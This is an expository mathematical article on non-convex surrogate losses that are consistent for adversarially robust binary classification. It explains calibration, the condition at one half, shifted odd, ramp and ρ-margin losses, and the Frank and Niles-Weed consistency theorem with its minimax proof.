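# Non-convex surrogate losses that are consistent for adversarially robust classification: shifted odd, ramp and ρ-margin losses

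## Surrogate losses and the adversarial 0-1 loss

Adversarially robust classification is the study of classifiers that stay accurate when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Neural networks that do very well on ordinary data often fail under such changes. Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the predicted label, and Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, mention a small advertisement sticker that makes a network misread a traffic sign. The obvious measure of robustness is the error rate when an adversary can slightly alter every input. Minimising that rate directly is NP-hard for most families of classifiers, and in practice infeasible at realistic sizes, so training minimises a surrogate loss that is easier to optimise.

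A low surrogate loss does not always lead to a low error rate. By 2006, statisticians had largely worked out when it does for ordinary classification, and many convex losses guarantee this. With an adversary present, no convex loss guarantees it for every data distribution, but some non-convex losses do.

### Scores, labels and margins

In binary classification, an input x is a vector of real numbers and its label y is either +1 or −1. Pairs (x, y) come from a distribution that the learner does not know. The learner produces a function f that assigns each input a real-valued score f(x). The predicted label is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Researchers have disagreed about which label a score of exactly zero should get, and the choice matters, but for now we use −1.

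The 0-1 loss is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Its average over the distribution, the classification risk, is the error rate. As a function of the score, the 0-1 loss is a step, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives this as the reason gradient methods cannot minimise it. A small change in the parameters almost never changes the loss, so the gradient gives no direction in which to move.

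The usual replacement is a margin loss, φ(α), where α = y f(x) is the margin. The margin is positive when the predicted label is correct, and it grows as the score moves further from zero on the correct side. Common choices are the hinge loss max(0, 1 − α) of support vector machines, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−α)) and the exponential loss e^(−α) of the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. All three are convex. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) explain in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that this is useful because, if the score is linear in the model's parameters, the average loss is a convex function of those parameters and efficient algorithms can find its minimum.

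Training can fail because the sample is finite, because the family of functions is too small to contain a good classifier, or because minimising the surrogate leads to the wrong function, and these problems can occur together. Bartlett and colleagues isolate the third problem by assuming that the learner knows the distribution and may choose any measurable function (in practice, almost any function). Most of the theory of adversarial surrogates makes the same idealised assumptions.

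### The adversary

An adversary may replace x with any x′ within distance ε of it, in some fixed norm. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, assume that the adversary knows both the function f and the true label. The adversarial 0-1 loss is 1 if some x′ in the ball around x receives the wrong label, and 0 otherwise. An input with label +1 counts as an error if f(x′) ≤ 0 for some x′ in its ball, and one with label −1 if f(x′) > 0 for some x′ in its ball. The adversarial classification risk is the average of this loss.

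The same worst case applied to a margin loss gives

sup φ(y f(x′)), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

which Frank and Niles-Weed call a supremum-based surrogate. Adversarial training, one of the most popular ways to make a classifier robust, is an attempt to minimise the average of this quantity over the training data.

For a continuous φ that never increases as the margin grows, the supremum has a simpler form:

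sup φ(y f(x′)) = φ(inf y f(x′)),

where both the supremum and the infimum run over the ball. In words, the worst loss in the ball is the loss at the smallest margin in the ball. To see why, write m for that smallest margin. Every margin in the ball is at least m, so no loss in the ball exceeds φ(m). The ball also contains points whose margins come as close to m as one likes, and by continuity their losses come as close to φ(m) as one likes.

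On the real line, the function f(x) = 2x gives the input x = 0.4 with label +1 a margin of 0.8 and a hinge loss of 0.2. An adversary with ε = 0.3 can push the input down to 0.1, where the margin is smallest at 0.2, so the supremum-based hinge loss is 0.8 while the adversarial 0-1 loss is still 0. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can reach −0.1, where the margin is −0.2, so the supremum-based hinge loss rises to 1.2 and the adversarial 0-1 loss to 1.

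Continuity of φ is needed when no point in the ball attains the smallest margin. The 0-1 loss is not continuous, which can matter when f is also discontinuous. If all of f's scores in the ball are positive but some are arbitrarily close to zero, an input with label +1 incurs no error, even though the infimum of the margin is zero. This cannot happen when f is continuous, because a continuous function on a closed ball in finite-dimensional space attains its minimum.

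A supremum over uncountably many points can fail to be measurable, so these averages might not exist. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that the worst-case losses are universally measurable, which is enough to integrate them.

### Conditional risk, calibration and consistency

Leave the adversary aside for a moment and look at a single input. Let η be the probability that its label is +1. If f gives it the score α, its expected loss is

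C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

This is the conditional risk, and C_φ*(η) denotes its infimum over all α. For the hinge loss at η = 0.8, the conditional risk reaches its minimum of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 at a score of 1, and it is 1 at a score of zero. For the 0-1 loss, the conditional risk is 1 − η for a positive score and η for any other, so its minimum is min(η, 1 − η), or 0.2 at η = 0.8.

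A loss φ is calibrated if, at each point, driving its conditional risk to the minimum also drives the conditional risk of the 0-1 loss to the minimum. More precisely, for every η and every ξ > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any score with conditional φ-risk within δ of the minimum C_φ*(η) has expected error within ξ of min(η, 1 − η). The hinge loss meets this requirement at η = 0.8. Every score of zero or below has conditional risk at least 1, which is 0.6 above the minimum, so any score with risk less than 0.6 above the minimum is positive and predicts the more likely label.

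Consistency is the corresponding property of whole functions. A function's excess risk is its risk minus the smallest attainable risk. A surrogate φ is consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of functions whose excess surrogate risk tends to zero also has excess classification risk tending to zero. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, with η = 0.8 at the first and η = 0.3 at the second. The smallest hinge risk is (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5, and a sequence of functions approaches it only if the scores approach 1 at the first input and −1 at the second. The error rate therefore eventually equals (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, the smallest possible.

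The definition uses sequences because a minimiser may not exist. For example, if every label is +1, the exponential loss keeps falling as the score grows, so no finite score minimises it.

In ordinary classification over all measurable functions, calibration and consistency are equivalent. The surrogate risk of f is the average of C_φ(η(x), f(x)) over the inputs. The score at one input does not affect the loss at another, so the risk can be minimised at each input separately, and the smallest risk is the average of C_φ*(η(x)). The excess risk of f is therefore an average of nonnegative excesses at single inputs. If that average tends to zero, the excess must be small except on a set of inputs whose probability tends to zero, and at the remaining inputs a calibrated loss gives the better label. The argument is weaker where η is very near one half, because the expected surrogate losses of the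 two labels may differ only slightly. But a wrong label at such a point adds only |2η − 1| to the error, which is close to zero.

Conversely, if calibration fails at some η, then φ is inconsistent for a distribution that puts all its probability on one input with that η. The scores for which calibration fails give a sequence of functions that proves this.

### The classical result for convex losses

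Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex loss φ is consistent for ordinary classification exactly when it is differentiable at zero and φ′(0) < 0. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet this condition, with slopes at zero of −1, −1/2 and −1 respectively. The hinge loss has a kink at 1, but the condition only requires differentiability at zero.

Half of the proof follows from the slope of the conditional risk at α = 0, which is ηφ′(0) − (1 − η)φ′(0) = (2η − 1)φ′(0). When η > 1/2 and φ′(0) < 0, this slope is negative, so a small positive score has lower conditional risk than a score of zero. Because the conditional risk is convex, it is no lower at negative scores than at zero. Every score of zero or less therefore has conditional risk strictly above the minimum. The case η < 1/2 is symmetric.

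A convex surrogate loss can fail to be consistent if it is not differentiable at zero, as an example from Bartlett and colleagues shows. Let φ(α) be e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. This function is strictly convex and decreasing, with a kink at zero. At η = 0.4 the correct label is −1. The slope of the conditional risk tends to −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 to the left of zero and to −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8 to the right, so the minimum is at zero. The scores 1, 1/2, 1/3, … therefore approach the minimal surrogate risk, even though each gives the label +1.

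A loss need not be convex to be consistent in ordinary classification; the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^α) is also consistent. Frank proves that a continuous, non-increasing loss φ that tends to zero for large margins, convex or not, is consistent exactly when C_φ*(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. This means that whenever one label is likelier than the other, some score must have a strictly lower expected loss than a score of zero. The criterion excludes η = 1/2 because both labels are equally good predictions there. The kinked loss fails the criterion at η = 0.4, where no score has an expected loss below φ(0) = 1.

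### A score of exactly zero

Both labels are equally good at η = 1/2 only if a score of zero produces a label. Bartlett and colleagues set sign(0) = −1 and remark that the choice doesn't matter as long as one is made. Frank and Niles-Weed do the same, while Meunier and colleagues use sign(0) = +1. Under either rule, a zero score is correct for exactly one of the two labels.

Awasthi and colleagues instead count an error whenever y f(x) ≤ 0, so a score of zero is wrong for both labels. The corrigendum to Bao, Scott and Sugiyama's 2020 paper *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* uses this rule for the adversarial 0-1 loss but sets sign(0) = +1 for the ordinary one. Counting zero as an error for both labels has some intuitive appeal, since a classifier that outputs zero is hardly robust.

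Meunier and colleagues object that counting a zero score as an error for both labels causes problems even without an adversary. Suppose all the probability is on the single input x = 0, with both labels equally likely. The surrogate risk of a score α is then (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2, which is never below φ(0) for convex φ, so the function that is zero everywhere is a minimiser. Under the double penalty its error rate is 1, whereas any non-zero score has an error rate of 1/2. Every convex loss, including the hinge and logistic losses, would therefore be inconsistent for ordinary classification, which contradicts the classical result. Fixing the sign of zero removes the contradiction, because the zero function then has error 1/2 like every other function.

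The objection is right for consistency over all measurable functions. It does less to weaken the negative results of Awasthi and colleagues and Bao and colleagues on convex losses under attack, because Meunier and colleagues obtain a similar negative result with the sign of zero fixed. Fixing the sign also makes it clear that the adversary causes the failure, whereas under the double penalty a convex loss may fail because of how ties are scored, with or without perturbations.

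### What changes when inputs share perturbations

Under attack the loss at x depends on the scores throughout the ball around x. Let m be the lowest score in the ball and M the highest. The adversary looks for a low score when the label is +1 and a high one when it is −1, so for a continuous, non-increasing φ the conditional risk becomes

ηφ(m) + (1 − η)φ(−M).

Adversarial calibration is defined like ordinary calibration, but with this expression in place of C_φ(η, α) and the adversarial 0-1 loss as the target. A function that is constant on the ball has m = M, so, as Meunier and colleagues observe, the smallest conditional risk at a single input is still C_φ*(η), the same as without an adversary.

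With several inputs, the smallest adversarial classification risk can be larger than the average of the minimums at each input. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are equally common, 0 always has label +1, 1 always has label −1, and ε = 0.6. A positive score on the whole ball around 0 protects the first input, and a negative score on the whole ball around 1 protects the second. No function can do both, because the point 0.5 lies in both balls and its score cannot be positive and negative at once. The adversary therefore succeeds against at least one of the two inputs, so the smallest adversarial classification risk is 1/2, although the minimum at each separate input is 0. The hinge loss φ shows a similar gap. Its minimum at each input is also 0, but the score s at 0.5 alone forces an average loss of at least (φ(s) + φ(−s))/2, which is never less than 1.

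Calibration is sufficient for consistency in ordinary classification because the smallest risk is the average of the pointwise minima. This no longer holds under attack, so a function can have almost no excess risk and still be far from the minimum at many inputs, and calibration implies nothing about those inputs. Calibration remains necessary, because the argument that puts all the probability on one input still works. The conflict vanishes when the classes lie more than 2ε apart, so that no two balls with different labels meet. More generally, Meunier and colleagues show that if some classifier has zero adversarial risk, every margin loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense is consistent under attack for that distribution.

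Bao and colleagues originally stated that a calibrated surrogate is always consistent. Awasthi and colleagues gave a counterexample for linear models, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum. The missing assumption was minimisability, which requires, roughly, that one function can come close to the smallest conditional risk at all inputs simultaneously. The example with two inputs, at 0 and 1, violates this assumption. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, likewise describes calibration under attack as necessary but not sufficient for consistency when the family of functions is restricted.

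Frank and Niles-Weed note that without an adversary, and with infinite scores allowed, φ is consistent precisely when every function that minimises the surrogate risk also minimises the classification risk. With an adversary, checking only exact minimisers can give the wrong answer. A sequence of functions can converge to a minimiser of both risks while the adversary defeats every function in the sequence, so a proof of adversarial consistency has to deal with the sequences themselves.

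## The three losses and the condition they must satisfy

The ramp, sigmoid and ρ-margin losses are older than the study of adversarial surrogates. Researchers introduced them for ordinary classification, where many convex losses are already consistent, because they wanted a loss with an upper limit. None of the three exceeds 1, however badly a classifier gets an example wrong.

### What the losses were first used for

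The ramp loss is

φ(α) = min{1, max{0, (1 − α)/2}}.

The ramp loss equals 1 for margins of −1 and below, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 1, and stays at 0 beyond that. Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, built a family of such losses by subtracting one hinge from another: R_s(α) = max(0, 1 − α) − max(0, s − α), where α is the margin and s < 1. Setting s = −1 and halving R_s gives the ramp loss.

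Collobert and colleagues used the ramp loss mainly to make support vector machines faster. A support vector machine trained with the hinge loss produces a weighted combination of training examples, called support vectors, which include every misclassified example. The number of support vectors therefore grows in proportion to the data. The ramp loss has zero slope at badly misclassified examples, so these drop out of the combination. On a handwritten-digit task with 10% label noise, replacing the hinge with a ramp cut the number of support vectors from 3,317 to 601, and the test error was 0.5% with either loss.

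The flat part also keeps a few outliers from dominating the average loss. An example with a margin of −10 has a hinge loss of 11 but a ramp loss of only 1. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) still cites both robustness to outliers and fewer support vectors as reasons to use a ramp loss.

The sigmoid loss, φ(α) = 1/(1 + e^α), has a similar shape without the corners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed a sigmoid loss for support vector machines in 2002, as an approximation to the 0-1 loss. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, found a further use for both the sigmoid and the ramp. Suppose that noise flips each training label with probability q < 1/2. Both losses satisfy φ(α) + φ(−α) = 1 for every α, so the expected loss on an example whose true margin is α becomes

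(1 − q)φ(α) + qφ(−α) = (1 − 2q)φ(α) + q.

The noise only rescales the risk and adds a constant, so the same functions minimise it. The standard convex losses lack this symmetry, and no useful convex loss can have it. If φ is convex and φ(α) + φ(−α) is constant, then φ is also concave, so its graph is a straight line. Since φ is never negative, it must be constant.

The ρ-margin loss comes from learning theory. For a width ρ > 0 it is

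φ(α) = min{1, max{0, 1 − α/ρ}},

which is 1 for every score of zero or below and falls linearly to 0 at ρ. Theorists use it to prove margin bounds, which limit a classifier's true error rate in terms of its margins on the training sample. It suits this purpose because it is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so its average is an upper bound on the error rate. Its slope is also never steeper than 1/ρ, which helps to keep the average on a sample close to the average over the distribution.

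### Shifted odd losses

Meunier and colleagues define a class that takes in all three. A shifted odd loss has the form

φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ), with λ ≥ 0 and τ > 0,

where ψ is continuous, never increases, strictly decreases near zero, and stays at or above −λ. It must also be odd, meaning that ψ(−u) = −ψ(u). Oddness turns the lower limit −λ into an upper limit λ, so φ stays between 0 and 2λ. It also means that half a turn about the point (τ, λ) leaves the graph of φ unchanged.

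For the sigmoid, λ = 1/2 and ψ(u) = 1/(1 + e^u) − 1/2, which gives the shifted sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(α − τ)). Meunier and colleagues call this the shifted logistic loss, but it is different from the convex logistic loss. The shifted ramp loss is min{1, max{0, (1 − α + τ)/2}}. Both shifts move the graph to the right, so a score must be larger by τ to give the same loss as without the shift.

The ρ-margin loss is also a shifted odd loss, though its formula shows no explicit shift. It equals 1/2 at α = ρ/2, so let u = α − ρ/2. Then 1 − α/ρ = 1/2 − u/ρ, which gives λ = 1/2, τ = ρ/2, and ψ(u) equal to −u/ρ clipped to [−1/2, 1/2]. When ρ = 2, the loss is the ramp loss shifted by 1, since (1 − (α − 1))/2 = 1 − α/2. Every other ρ-margin loss is this function with the scores multiplied by 2/ρ. If the learner may choose any measurable function, multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't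 change the predicted labels or the set of available functions, so either all ρ-margin losses are consistent or none is.

### The hard case: two identical classes

At an input with η = 1/2, both labels are equally good predictions in ordinary classification, but an adversary can still increase the expected error. If the classifier's scores have the same sign throughout the ball around the input, the adversary cannot change the prediction, and the expected error is 1/2. If the ball contains scores of both signs, the adversary can find a wrong prediction for either label, and the expected error is 1.

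Frank and Niles-Weed adapt an example from Meunier and colleagues that shows why this condition matters. The two labels are equally likely, and the inputs for each label are uniformly distributed on the same ball of radius R around the origin. The perturbation radius is ε = 2R, so the adversary can move any input to any other point of the ball. The function f_n gives the score 1/n to the centre and −1/n to every other point.

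When the label is +1, the adversary ensures the input is off the centre, where the score is −1/n. When the label is −1, the adversary ensures the input is at the centre, where the score is 1/n. Both predictions are wrong, so the adversarial error of f_n is 1 for every n. Any constant function has an adversarial error of 1/2. No function does better, because the two labels are equally likely at every input, which makes the error at least 1/2 even without an adversary.

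The surrogate risk is just as easy to compute. For both labels the smallest margin within reach is −1/n, so the risk of f_n is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows. The optimum is C_φ*(1/2), the same as without an adversary, because constant functions come as close to it as one likes. If φ(0) equals this optimum, the functions f_n minimise the surrogate risk while the adversary defeats every one of them on every input. A loss can therefore be consistent under attack only if

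C_φ*(1/2) < φ(0).

This is the condition at one half, which requires some non-zero score to have a lower expected loss than a score of zero when both labels are equally likely. The next table gives the results of the example for several losses, using natural logarithms for the logistic loss. The shift of 0.2 comes from the experiments of Awasthi and colleagues.

| Loss | Surrogate risk of f₁₀ | Limit, φ(0) | Optimum, C_φ*(1/2) | Condition holds |
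|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.100 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Ramp, no shift | 0.550 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid, no shift | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Ramp shifted by 0.2 | 0.650 | 0.6 | 0.5 | yes |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin, any ρ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

Under the hinge loss, f₁₀ is within 0.1 of the optimum and f₁₀₀ within 0.01, yet both have an adversarial error of 1, which cannot be detected from the surrogate risk. The ρ-margin loss gives every f_n a risk of 1, twice the optimum, so a procedure that nearly minimises the risk cannot return any of them. With the sigmoid shifted by 1, the risk of f_n falls as n grows but never goes below 0.731.

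The large perturbation radius is used only for convenience. In their version, Meunier and colleagues put all the probability on one input x with η = 1/2 and set f_n to −1/n at x and 1/n everywhere else. The same calculation then works for every ε > 0, which is why ε does not appear in the condition.

### Why convexity rules a loss out

When φ is convex, φ(0) is at most (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2, the conditional risk at η = 1/2, because 0 is the midpoint of α and −α. So C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0), and every convex loss fails the condition. Shifting a convex loss leaves it convex, so the shifted hinge max{0, 1 − α + τ} also fails.

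Bao and colleagues explain that where the labels are almost equally likely, minimising a convex loss favours scores near zero on average. These scores lie close to the decision boundary, where a small perturbation can most easily reverse the prediction. The hinge loss at η = 1/2 is a mild case. Its expected value is the same for all scores from −1 to 1 and higher outside that range, so moving a score away from zero never lowers it.

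### Why non-convexity is not enough

The unshifted ramp and sigmoid losses are not convex, but they also fail to be adversarially consistent. Since φ(α) + φ(−α) = 1, the conditional risk at η = 1/2 is 1/2 for every score. A score of zero is therefore as good as any other, which is enough for the argument with f_n to apply. Meunier and colleagues prove the same for every unshifted odd loss λ + ψ(α), where the sum is always 2λ. Zhong finds a similar result for restricted families of functions. Under mild assumptions on the family, neither the convex losses nor the unshifted sigmoid admits a useful bound on adversarial error.

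The symmetry that causes this failure also makes the ramp and sigmoid losses tolerant to label noise. If φ(α) + φ(−α) equals a constant K, then φ(0) and C_φ*(1/2) both equal K/2. No loss can therefore satisfy both the noise-tolerance condition of Ghosh and colleagues and the condition at one half. Their condition is sufficient for noise tolerance, but they do not show that it is necessary, so a loss that does not meet it might still tolerate label noise and satisfy the condition at one half.

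Shifting an odd loss to the right breaks the symmetry in a useful direction. Because ψ is odd,

C_φ(1/2, α) = λ + (ψ(α − τ) − ψ(α + τ))/2.

The difference in brackets is never negative because ψ never increases, and it tends to zero as α grows because both terms approach the same limit. The infimum is therefore λ. At a score of zero, the loss is λ + ψ(−τ), which is more than λ because ψ strictly decreases near zero. Every shifted odd loss thus satisfies the condition, and φ(0) exceeds C_φ*(1/2) by ψ(−τ).

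For the sigmoid, this gap is about 0.05 at τ = 0.2 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and it approaches 1/2 for large shifts. For the ramp, it is τ/2 up to τ = 1 and 1/2 beyond that. For the ρ-margin loss, it is 1/2 at every ρ. Any positive shift is enough to satisfy the condition, but a shift to the left has the opposite effect. When the sigmoid is shifted left by 1, its loss at a score of zero is 0.269, and at η = 1/2 the expected loss is higher at every other score.

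### Asymmetry without a shift

Bao and colleagues also study a loss that meets the condition without a shift, which they call the modified squared loss. It equals 1 for α ≤ 0, (1 − α)² for α between 0 and 1, and 0 for larger α. The sum φ(α) + φ(−α) is 2 at α = 0, falls as |α| grows, and stays at 1 once |α| ≥ 1. So C_φ*(1/2) = 1/2, which is less than φ(0) = 1, as the condition requires.

Unlike the ρ-margin loss, this loss is not a shifted odd loss. If it were, the flat parts on either side would force its centre of symmetry to be (1/2, 1/2), but the loss at a score of 1/2 is 1/4. The condition still holds if the graph is moved left by less than 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. After a move of 0.2, for example, the average loss over the two labels is 0.8² = 0.64 at a score of zero, which is still above the 0.5 at a large score.

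The sum φ(α) + φ(−α) must therefore be lower somewhere away from zero than at zero. The sum for the hinge loss also varies, but it fails this condition because it is lowest around zero and rises further out. Bao and colleagues work with linear models of unit norm, for which a separate condition involving ε applies. The clipped squared loss with no shift satisfies that condition too.

### How unusual the hard case is

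The ball example gives both classes exactly the same distribution, which is not a realistic learning problem, and Frank calls it "fairly atypical". It shows that a convex loss fails for some distribution, but not how many others it fails for. Frank (2024) answers this question for distributions that have a density in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*.

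An adversarial Bayes classifier is a set A of inputs such that predicting +1 on A and −1 elsewhere gives the smallest possible adversarial error. A distribution may have several. Two of them, A₁ and A₂, are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains their intersection and lies inside their union is also optimal. Some losses, such as the hinge, are consistent in ordinary classification but have C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0). Frank proves that such a loss is consistent under attack for a given distribution exactly when all the adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy.

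In the ball example, predicting +1 everywhere and predicting −1 everywhere are both optimal, with an error of 1/2. The set containing only the centre, which the f_n use, lies between them and has an error of 1, so the two optimal classifiers are not equivalent.

More ordinary distributions can behave the same way. Let the two classes be equally likely Gaussians on the real line with the same variance and different means. Once ε is at least half the distance between the means, the adversary can shift the two classes so that they coincide, both constant predictions become optimal, and convex losses are not consistent. For smaller ε, convex losses are consistent. If the Gaussians have the same mean but different variances, convex losses are consistent for every ε.

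Convex losses can fail even when the perturbations are small. Frank cites a distribution for which equivalence fails at every ε > 0, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique, and there is still no general account of when equivalence holds. Whether a convex loss works therefore depends on a property of the data distribution, which the learner does not know. The condition at one half removes that dependence.

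### The calibration theorems and the ρ-margin loss

Meunier and colleagues derive the condition while studying calibration, and prove two theorems about a continuous margin loss φ and any ε > 0.

To be calibrated under attack, φ must be calibrated in the ordinary sense, and zero must not minimise (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2. The second requirement restates the condition at one half, and the one-input example above proves it.

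A loss φ that satisfies the condition at one half is calibrated under attack if it also never increases, strictly decreases in a neighbourhood of zero, and is calibrated in the ordinary sense. The theorem gives the stronger property of uniform calibration, in which a single tolerance δ works for all inputs and all values of η.

The shifted sigmoid meets the requirement of strict decrease at every τ, and the shifted ramp meets it when τ < 1. The ρ-margin loss and the ramp with τ ≥ 1 equal 1 for all scores up to zero, so they do not strictly decrease to the left of zero, and the theorem does not cover them. Meunier and colleagues nevertheless consider the requirement harmless for the usual losses.

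The paper's definition of shifted odd losses is less strict, requiring ψ to be strictly decreasing only near its zero, which means that φ must be strictly decreasing near α = τ. The ρ-margin loss qualifies because its slope is −1/ρ around ρ/2. Another proposition in the paper states that every shifted odd loss is calibrated under attack. However, the proof relies on the sufficiency theorem and assumes that ψ is strictly decreasing everywhere. As written, it proves the proposition for the shifted sigmoid but not for the ρ-margin loss.

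The conclusion is nevertheless correct, and a short argument shows that strict decrease is unnecessary. Suppose the ball around x contains one point with a positive score and another with a score of zero or less. If the label is +1, the adversary can move to the second point, and if it is −1, to the first. Because φ never increases, the loss is at least φ(0) either way, and so is the conditional risk. The smallest attainable risk C_φ*(η) is never larger than C_φ*(1/2), because C_φ* is a concave function of η and takes the same value at η and 1 − η. Whatever η is, scores of both signs therefore put the conditional risk above its minimum by at least

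φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2),

which the condition makes positive. Any function whose excess is smaller than this has scores of a single sign throughout the ball, and the adversary cannot change its prediction. At η = 1/2 either sign is optimal. At any other η, ordinary calibration ensures that the sign is the right one once the excess is small enough.

The threshold for the ρ-margin loss is 1/2. Its ordinary calibration needs no separate check either, because Frank and Niles-Weed prove that any continuous, non-increasing loss that tends to zero for large margins is calibrated if it satisfies the condition at one half. They prove that such a loss is also consistent under attack. Neither result requires the loss to be strictly decreasing.

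## Why the condition is enough for consistency

The calibration theorems treat one input at a time, so they leave open whether shifted odd losses are still consistent when the balls around different inputs overlap. Meunier and colleagues proved partial results and conjectured that they are. In 2023, Frank and Niles-Weed proved the conjecture as part of a theorem that covers most margin losses.

### Partial results and a conjecture

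Meunier and colleagues prove full consistency only in the case mentioned earlier, where the smallest attainable adversarial error is zero and ordinary calibration is enough. Some classifier then has almost no adversarial error. If we keep the signs of its scores but set their size to a large value, its worst-case loss is close to the infimum of φ at almost every input, so the smallest surrogate risk is that infimum. Any other function with a risk close to the infimum must also have a worst-case loss close to it at most inputs, and calibration then ensures a correct prediction throughout the ball. For example, the logistic loss has infimum 0 and is at least 0.693 for a wrong prediction. If the average worst-case loss is 0.00693, the adversary can succeed on at most 1% of inputs.

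For general distributions, Meunier and colleagues consider odd losses, shifted or not, scaled to go from 1 at very negative margins to 0 at very positive ones. The sigmoid, ramp and ρ-margin losses all have this form. For every such loss, the smallest adversarial surrogate risk equals the smallest adversarial error. The surrogate minimum is no larger than the minimum error because making a nearly optimal classifier's scores very large, without changing their signs, brings the worst-case loss close to 1 where the adversary can cause an error and close to 0 elsewhere. Since φ(α) + φ(−α) ≥ 1, C_φ*(η) equals min(η, 1 − η), the smallest expected error at a point, so the surrogate minimum is also no smaller at any single point. A minimax theorem, explained below, extends this to the whole distribution.

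For the ρ-margin loss, equal optimal risks alone imply consistency. This loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so a function's adversarial error is at most its surrogate risk. If the surrogate risk tends to the common optimum, the error therefore does too. Frank and Niles-Weed later used this argument to derive a linear error bound. The argument does not work for the shifted sigmoid, which is below 1 at every score and therefore below the 0-1 loss on errors.

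The other results concern optimal attacks. An attack moves each input by at most ε and keeps its label. It is optimal for a loss if it maximises the smallest risk attainable on the moved data. Meunier and colleagues show that their losses have the same optimal attacks as the 0-1 loss. They also show that if a sequence of functions minimises the adversarial surrogate risk, its error on data moved by any fixed optimal attack tends to the smallest adversarial error.

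This is weaker than consistency because the attack is fixed before the functions are chosen, whereas a real adversary sees the function first. In the earlier example on a ball, the two classes are identical, so leaving every input in place is an optimal attack. The functions f_n have an error of 1/2 on the unmoved data, which is the lowest possible, but an adversary who knows f_n can raise the error to 1.

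None of these results requires a positive shift, so they also hold for the unshifted sigmoid, which is not consistent. A proof of consistency must therefore use the shift. Meunier and colleagues call it "the key element that we miss". They expected the shift to push the scores towards plus or minus infinity everywhere within ε of the data, but they could not prove consistency this way.

### The theorem and the plan of its proof

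Frank and Niles-Weed assume that φ is continuous, non-increasing and non-negative, and that it tends to 0 for large margins. They prove that such a loss is adversarially consistent over all measurable functions if and only if

C_φ*(1/2) < φ(0).

The ball example proves that the condition is necessary, and the rest of the proof shows that it is sufficient for every data distribution and every ε. Every shifted odd loss satisfies the condition, and subtracting a constant makes the loss's limit zero without changing any excess risk. The theorem therefore confirms the conjecture for all shifted odd losses.

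The proof compares the real adversary with a fixed optimal attack. Once the attack is fixed, the moved data form an ordinary classification problem, in which each point can have its own best score. The proof must then show that, for a sequence minimising the surrogate risk, the real adversary eventually causes almost no more errors than the fixed attack.

### Attacks as moved distributions

For each label, +1 and −1, an attack turns the distribution of inputs into a new one. It may split the probability at one input among several destinations. The distributions that an attack can produce from a given one form a ball of radius ε in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Each plan for moving probability from one distribution to another has a longest move, and the distance between the two distributions is the smallest of these longest moves over all plans. This distance applies the same limit to every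 input, whereas other Wasserstein distances average over the moves and would therefore allow an adversary to move a few inputs very far.

If an attack moves an input x with label +1 to a point x′ in the ball around x, the loss φ(f(x′)) is at most the largest loss in that ball. The ordinary surrogate risk of f on the moved data is therefore at most its adversarial surrogate risk on the original data. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove that attacks can bring the two risks arbitrarily close. Minimising the adversarial surrogate risk is thus a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses f and the adversary responds with an attack.

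If the adversary has to choose first, the learner faces an ordinary classification problem and can pick the best score at each point. The smallest risk is then the average of C_φ*(η′) over the moved data, where η′ is the probability of label +1 at a point after the attack. Going first cannot help the adversary, so this average is never more than the smallest adversarial surrogate risk. The minimax theorem states that going first does not hurt the adversary either:

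smallest adversarial surrogate risk = largest average of C_φ*(η′) over all attacks.

It also states that some attack attains the maximum.

In the earlier example with inputs at 0 (label +1) and 1 (label −1) and ε = 0.6, the adversary can move both inputs to 0.5, where η′ = 1/2. For the 0-1 loss, the average is min(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2, which matches the smallest adversarial error found earlier. For the hinge loss, the average is C_φ*(1/2) = 1, which is the risk of the function that is zero everywhere.

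The difficult part is showing that the adversary loses nothing by going first. Standard duality theorems need a convex problem, but for a non-convex φ the surrogate risk is not a convex function of f. Frank and Niles-Weed replace φ(f) and φ(−f) with two separate non-negative functions, h₁ and h₀, which must satisfy

ηh₁(x) + (1 − η)h₀(x) ≥ C_φ*(η)

at every x and for every η between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is convex in h₁ and h₀, so a classical duality theorem applies. They then show that the relaxation does not lower the minimum. To do this, they solve the problem for the exponential loss and extract a function η̂ that gives a probability of label +1 at every point the adversary can reach. Choosing the best score for η̂(x) at each x gives a minimiser of the original problem, and the same η̂ works for every loss φ that meets their assumptions.

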